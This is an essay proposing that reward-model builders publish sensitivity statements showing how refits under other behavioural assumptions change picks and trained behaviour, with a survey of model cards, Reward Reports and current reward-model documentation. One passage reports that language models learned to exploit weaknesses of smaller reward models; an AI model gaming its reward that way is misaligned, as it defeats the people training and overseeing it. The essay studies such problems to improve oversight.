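*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) refitted a last layer on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings with 50 random seeds. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, every refitted reward model picked the best of the same eight responses. A sensitivity report could use a fixed set like this and give the share of prompts on which each alternative assumption changes the pick.

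The analyst should compare the share of picks that changes with an assumption to the share that changes with the random seed. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on data like their training data. Two models whose underlying language models had started from different random seeds chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. If changing the noise distribution alters 10% of the picks and changing the seed alters 50%, the variation between seeds is the more urgent problem for the builder. The analyst should also keep the same seeds when comparing assumptions, or this variation will hide the effect of the assumptions.

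A builder who uses the scores in reinforcement learning needs to know more than which response the reward model chooses, because the size of the gaps between scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is optimal for picking the best of several, but can train a worse policy than a less accurate one.

Suppose a language model starts out equally likely to produce B or C, and training follows the exponential rule from the previous section, with rewards divided by 0.1. With β = 1, the trained model produces C 99% of the time if γ is 0.99, 72% if γ is 0.97 and 3% if γ is 0.95. C scores higher in the first two cases, so a report that listed only the higher-scoring response would not show that B rises from 1% to 28% of the trained model's output between them.

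An analyst can calculate these probabilities for a fixed list of responses directly from the scores, with very little computation. Real training also changes which responses the policy produces, and some may be unlike any on the list. To measure that effect, the builder has to train a separate policy under each of at least two of the assumptions that matter most, then compare how the policies behave.

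## What builders disclose now and what a sensitivity statement could add

Builders who have refitted a reward model under several assumptions can publish the results in the model cards and technical reports they already write. Both have room for a sensitivity analysis, but the best-known templates contain no question about the behavioural model.

### What the templates cover

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a page or two about it. Their template has nine sections, on the model's details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. They mainly wanted builders to break results down by group, because commercial face-recognition systems had made far more errors on some groups, such as darker-skinned women.

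The template covers assumptions only in general terms. Builders state the model type partly to show what assumptions it encodes. They also explain how they measured uncertainty, for example with a standard deviation or an average of five runs. These measures would cover sampling error and variation between training runs, but not the effect of assuming a different rule for how people choose.

One of the two sample cards describes something close to a reward model, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, which learned from crowdworkers' labels to predict whether people will find a comment toxic. The card defines "toxic" and compares two versions of the classifier, the first of which did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The card does not explain how Jigsaw combined labels when crowdworkers disagreed, or whether combining them differently would have changed the scores.

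Mitchell and colleagues also suggested that digital cards include a slider to show how performance changes with the decision threshold. A reward model's card could have a similar slider for the assumed share of random answers, next to a fixed set of responses whose ranking updates as the reader moves the slider.

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to what a sensitivity analysis needs. They propose a document about what a system optimises, with a log of changes, that the builder keeps updating after deployment. The builder explains how they engineered the reward, how they scaled any parts they added together, and what biases might arise in measuring it. Scaling matters because the rationality parameter β can change decisions once a builder adds a learned score to a hand-set reward. Gilbert and colleagues also want builders to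 compare, where applicable, how the system would behave under "counterfactual specifications", such as a different set of actions.

None of the questions in Reward Reports concerns how people's choices arise from what they want. The question about the planning horizon, for instance, refers to the machine's horizon, not that of the people who supplied the data. A builder could answer every question about a reward learned from short-sighted people without mentioning that they might be short-sighted. But a sensitivity analysis would fit easily under measurement or counterfactual specifications, so builders who already write Reward Reports would not need a new document.

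### What builders write when they have a template

A template has little effect if builders leave most of it blank. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined 132 documents, most of them from 2022 or earlier. Fifty were cards for popular models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, 28 came from companies, and 24 were model cards on GitHub. The other 30 were GitHub documents not presented as model cards. The researchers turned the template into 22 yes-or-no questions about whether a document covered a topic, however briefly.

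Eighteen of the 22 topics each appeared in fewer than half of the documents. Of the documents, 32% said when not to use the model, 35% discussed bias or ethics, and under 10% described a process for dealing with ethical problems. Hugging Face calls every model's description a "model card" and publishes guidance on writing one, but its cards contained about as much information on average as the GitHub documents that did not mention model cards.

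These figures probably understate what builders had disclosed somewhere, because the raters mostly did not follow links. In 45 of the 132 cases, the document linked to an academic paper without summarising its key information. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured how much such links matter in an audit of 26 models that write code, covering 77 documents and 20 topics such as privacy, licensing and workers' pay. A language model scored each document from 0 to 5 on each topic, according to how specific and checkable the information was. Its scores exactly matched human annotators' scores in about 76% of cases.

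The average score rose from 1.77 for the cards alone to 2.82 when Xu and colleagues included the documents the cards linked to. Existing standards for model cards and dataset cards cover 14 of the 20 topics, but technical papers had the strongest disclosure on ten of those 14. For example, all 26 cards left out Hugging Face's special field for carbon emissions, although some of the papers gave figures. Anyone checking whether a builder has tested a behavioural assumption should therefore read the paper as well as the card, and confirm which model the paper describes, because Xu and colleagues found that some links led to information about a different version or a related model.

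Reading all the linked documents did not help on every topic. No card had any information about fair wages, and the average with those documents included was still only 1.04. Learning a reward model means interpreting the choices of the people who label data, so poor documentation of their work is also a problem for sensitivity analysis.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers that appeared at major language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025. On a test set of 72 tasks, the language model agreed with the final human labels 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

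| Detail of the labelling task | Share of tasks reporting it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| The guidelines themselves | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers most often reported the size and staffing of the task. They less often reported details that would help an analyst judge how careful the raters were, and therefore which values of β are plausible. They also often left out how much annotators agreed and how the researchers resolved disagreements. Resolving disagreements by majority vote can change which response a reward model scores highest. Kunilovskaya and colleagues selected papers by searching for words related to annotation, so reporting across the field may be worse. Researchers may also have followed a practice without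 reporting it.

Reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, but the improvement slowed after the venues introduced a checklist in 2022 with questions about annotation. The checklist's main ideas may already have been spreading by then, so this is only weak evidence that checklists fail. It does suggest that adding another question to an existing form would not be enough.

### What builders say about current reward models

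In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe eight open reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. They state that they used only the Bradley–Terry objective, so readers know the noise model. They also report that human annotators followed a written protocol with guidelines for different levels of controversy, and that language models labelled further pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels.

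Liu and colleagues made two decisions that affect what an analyst could learn about raters. They merged the verdicts of several language models into one label per pair, which hides how divided the verdicts were. They also selected data partly by whether the labels were consistent with reward models they had already trained. This selection removes disagreement, so the fitted score gaps may be larger than the original choices imply. A builder could check this by refitting on a random sample of the unselected comparisons.

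Liu and colleagues also compared Bradley–Terry with other loss functions, but by benchmark score. Among models built on Gemma 2 27B, their own earlier model had the highest average over seven benchmarks, though they caution that this may not hold for other model families. Their model averaged 71.2 and a rival, LDL-Reward, averaged 71.0, but LDL-Reward was 3.4 points better on one benchmark and 2.3 points worse on another. Two reward models can be almost equally accurate overall and still score different responses higher, and a builder switching between them would want to know which responses those are.

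Builders who publish shorter cards often leave the details to another document. In its card for *Qwen2.5-CascadeRL-RM-72B*, NVIDIA names the Bradley–Terry objective and refers readers to a technical report for the rest. Its card for *Llama 3.3 Nemotron 70B Reward* (2025) compares the model with other Bradley–Terry reward models and links to a paper on its training. When NVIDIA released *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026) in March, the card referred to a technical report that was still "coming soon".

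The most elaborate recent example is a reward model with 550 billion parameters that NVIDIA released in June 2026, after using it to train its Nemotron 3 Ultra language model. It is a generative reward model, meaning a language model that writes out its evaluation. It reads two responses, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair from 1 ("Response 1 is much better") to 6 ("Response 2 is much better"). In the model card, NVIDIA (2026) explains both scales and lists the training data at length, but does not include a noise model, describe how raters differed or report a refit under another assumption.

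NVIDIA's technical report adds that the company trained the model to predict both kinds of score, using a reinforcement learning method from an earlier report. NVIDIA built such a large reward model because its language models had increasingly learned to exploit the weaknesses of smaller reward models. After each round of training, the company tested the language model on internal chat benchmarks and collected new data to fix the problems it found.

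A generative reward model has no explicit formula for how raters choose, but using its scores as rewards still assumes that every one-point step is worth the same, because reinforcement learning maximises the average score. Suppose one style of answer always scores 4, while another scores 5 half the time and 2 otherwise. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so training favours the first style. If people value the step from 4 to 5 more than twice as much as each lower step, the second style is better. A builder could report this breakdown point without retraining the reward model, because it depends only on the scores.

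Researchers already train reward models under different assumptions, though usually to find the most accurate model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same prompts and responses. This let them compare Bradley–Terry with regression, which predicts the ratings directly. They found that the two performed similarly and then combined them. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses signs of how strongly raters prefer a response, such as how much they agree. Its best version scored 3.0 percentage points higher than Bradley–Terry on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a wider family of probabilistic models and proves that Bradley–Terry is a special case.

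In each of these projects, the researchers had at least two reward models. They could have done a sensitivity analysis by scoring the same responses with two of them and counting how often the top-scoring response differed.

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests whether the probabilities predicted by Bradley–Terry reward models are accurate. If a model gives a response a 70% chance of being the best of four, that response should be the best about 70% of the time. Poor calibration would be a warning about the assumed noise, but the test uses questions with a known correct answer, so it measures errors about correctness, not rater behaviour. Good calibration on raters' own choices would not show that the assumed noise is right either, for the same reason that accuracy on held-out choices does not.

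### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimise. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a standard form for this documentation. Providers must give it to regulators on request but do not have to publish it. The logistic curve, the discount factor and the rule for combining raters' votes are assumptions that help determine what a model optimises, so a regulator could reasonably expect to find them in the form.

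*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) suggested updating the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to refer to Reward Reports. The proposal's long-term aim is a certificate for reinforcement learning systems, with a standardised report as part of the certification procedure. A sensitivity statement could become one section of that report.

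### A one-page statement

The statement proposed here has six items. The table shows them completed for the worked example in the previous section, about whether option B is worth more than option C.

| Item | Entry for the worked example |
|---|---|
| Assumptions and their source | Discount factor 0.99, β = 1 and logistic noise, all by convention |
| Decision the reward will drive | Whether to give people B or C when both are available immediately |
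| Results under named alternatives | Baseline: B is worth 1.55, so C is better. Normal noise: 1.61, C better. Discount factor 0.95: 2.35, B better. β = 0.5: 2.002, B barely better |
| Local sensitivities | A 1% fall in the discount factor raises B's value by about 10%. A 1% fall in β raises it by about 0.3% |
| Breakdown points and scale | Discount factor 0.965 (53% a year if a step is a month, against 13% at the baseline), or β = 0.501 |
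| Assumptions not tested | That everyone has the same β and discount factor, and that one discount factor applies at every delay |

The first row is the easiest to complete and may be the most revealing. "By convention" is an acceptable source for an assumption, but readers should know when it is the only source. Better evidence would come from repeating questions to measure how often raters contradict themselves, or from offering choices at several delays to measure their patience.

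The builder has to name the decision the reward will be used for, because the same reward can be reliable for one use and unreliable for another. A company that will only pick the best of several responses can report just the share of picks that change, but a company that will use the scores for reinforcement learning should also report changes in the trained model's behaviour. Builders should express the breakdown points on a scale that readers can judge, such as an annual interest rate or a share of careless answers.

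The last row keeps readers from assuming that a model passed a test when the builder reports no result. The builder should also identify the exact release of the reward model at the top of the page, because Xu and colleagues found mismatched documents.

Which assumptions deserve a refit depends on the data.

| Assumption | Demonstrations and attempts with several steps | Pairs of single responses |
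|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | Vary it, and state what rules out reward shaping | Drops out |
| Options the person considered | Vary them | Usually known, since raters see both responses |
| What raters judge | For compared attempts, try total reward and regret | State the instructions |
| Shape of the noise | Vary it | Vary it, with at least one curve far from the logistic |
| How careful people are | Estimate β separately for each source of data | Estimate β separately for each group of raters |
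| Combining people who disagree | Check whether one reward fits everyone | Compare individual votes with majority labels |
| Mix of responses | Does not arise for demonstrations | Reweight it, since it affects average win rates |

For a typical chatbot, a first statement could report four refits: one that allows for 10% random answers, one that replaces the logistic curve with a curve that is flat near zero, one that gives each group of raters its own β, and one that trains on individual votes instead of majority labels. Local sensitivities are more useful for models learned from demonstrations, where readers are likely to have a particular discount factor in mind and can make the correction themselves.

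The five questions Xu and colleagues used for scoring would also work for judging a finished statement. They start with whether the builder mentions a topic and end with whether they provide something checkable, such as a link or a figure. A builder who writes only "we considered annotator noise" would pass the first question and fail the second. To pass all five, the builder could write that allowing for 10% random answers changed the chosen response on 8% of 1,000 prompts, and link to the prompts.

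### Objections

Refitting a reward model with 550 billion parameters a dozen times would take a great deal of compute, but most of the work doesn't require a model that large. A builder can refit the last layer on stored embeddings, or train a smaller reward model on the same comparisons. The Skywork models, for instance, range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so a builder could use the smallest for the full set of alternatives and the largest for one or two checks. A builder who has already tried several loss functions would need to do little more than score one set of responses with each model.

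Checking other people's statements could be fairly cheap too. Kunilovskaya and colleagues spent about €8,300 using a language model to extract details from nearly 2,000 papers. Labelling their 72 test tasks by hand cost an estimated €6,300 in staff time.

A builder who decides which alternatives to report can choose ones that change almost nothing, such as a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show how much such a choice can matter in tests for social bias. They asked one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write about people from four groups defined by gender and religion, and counted how often it used stereotyped words. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, but below 5% for all of them when it wrote a human-resources memo. An auditor could therefore honestly report either result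 by choosing which task to use.

Researchers would use the proposed Fairness Cards to disclose the prompts, settings and scoring rules behind a result. Disclosure helps readers notice a narrow choice of tests, but it does not show them what a wider choice would have found. For a sensitivity statement, the builder should therefore publish the list of alternatives before fitting the model, or let an outside group choose them. A standard set for all builders would also make statements comparable. But builders might design reward models around the standard set, so outsiders should be able to add one or two alternatives each time.

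An honest builder can also miss the assumption that matters, as Gourinchas and Parker did with the interest rate. Derivatives are useful because a builder can calculate them for many assumptions, then refit the model with changes to those that have the largest effects.

A small derivative may lead readers to think an assumption is harmless when a larger change to it would reverse the conclusion. Builders can guard against this by printing at least one refit beside every derivative, at the far end of the range they consider plausible. If the two disagree badly, readers should use the refit. A builder who cannot run even one refit should state how large a change the derivative covers and list anything larger under "assumptions not tested".

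Companies may not want to reveal who labelled their data or what the raters said. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that builders need not reveal proprietary training techniques in model cards. A sensitivity statement contains mostly results, such as the share of picks that change. Builders can calculate these on public prompts without releasing any comparisons, and can call the groups of raters A, B and C instead of identifying them.

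Secrecy is a bigger problem for verification, because readers who can't see the data have to trust the builder's figures. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and they also recommend third-party audits. An auditor with confidential access could rerun one refit chosen at random, which would be much less work than repeating the whole analysis and would still discourage invented results. In Europe, a builder could also give regulators a fuller statement than it publishes.

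The most serious objection to a sensitivity statement is that builders can test the final system instead. People will use that system and never see the reward model, so if the system behaves well in thorough tests, it may not matter how its reward depends on a discount factor. This is right for some tasks. When a program can check whether code passes its tests or a calculation is correct, nobody has to infer what people want, and a sensitivity statement would add little. NVIDIA trained much of Nemotron 3 Ultra with checks of this kind and used its reward model for conversation, where no such check exists.

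In conversation, human raters or another reward model must judge whether the behaviour in a test was good. Human raters may have the same weakness for long or flattering answers as the raters who supplied the training data, and another reward model may share the first one's assumptions. The system would then pass the test because of the error that the test should have found. Tests also cover only the situations their designers thought to include, and two rewards can lead to the same behaviour in all of these but different behaviour elsewhere. A sensitivity analysis can help find the situations that the tests missed, since prompts on which two refits disagree are good candidates for new tests.

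Vladimirova and colleagues list findings that would make their proposal less urgent, such as evidence that results stay the same across a wide range of prompts. A proposal for sensitivity statements should do the same. A single line in the model card would be enough if builders published these statements for many reward models, with outsiders picking the alternative assumptions, and the chosen responses rarely changed more than they do between random seeds.
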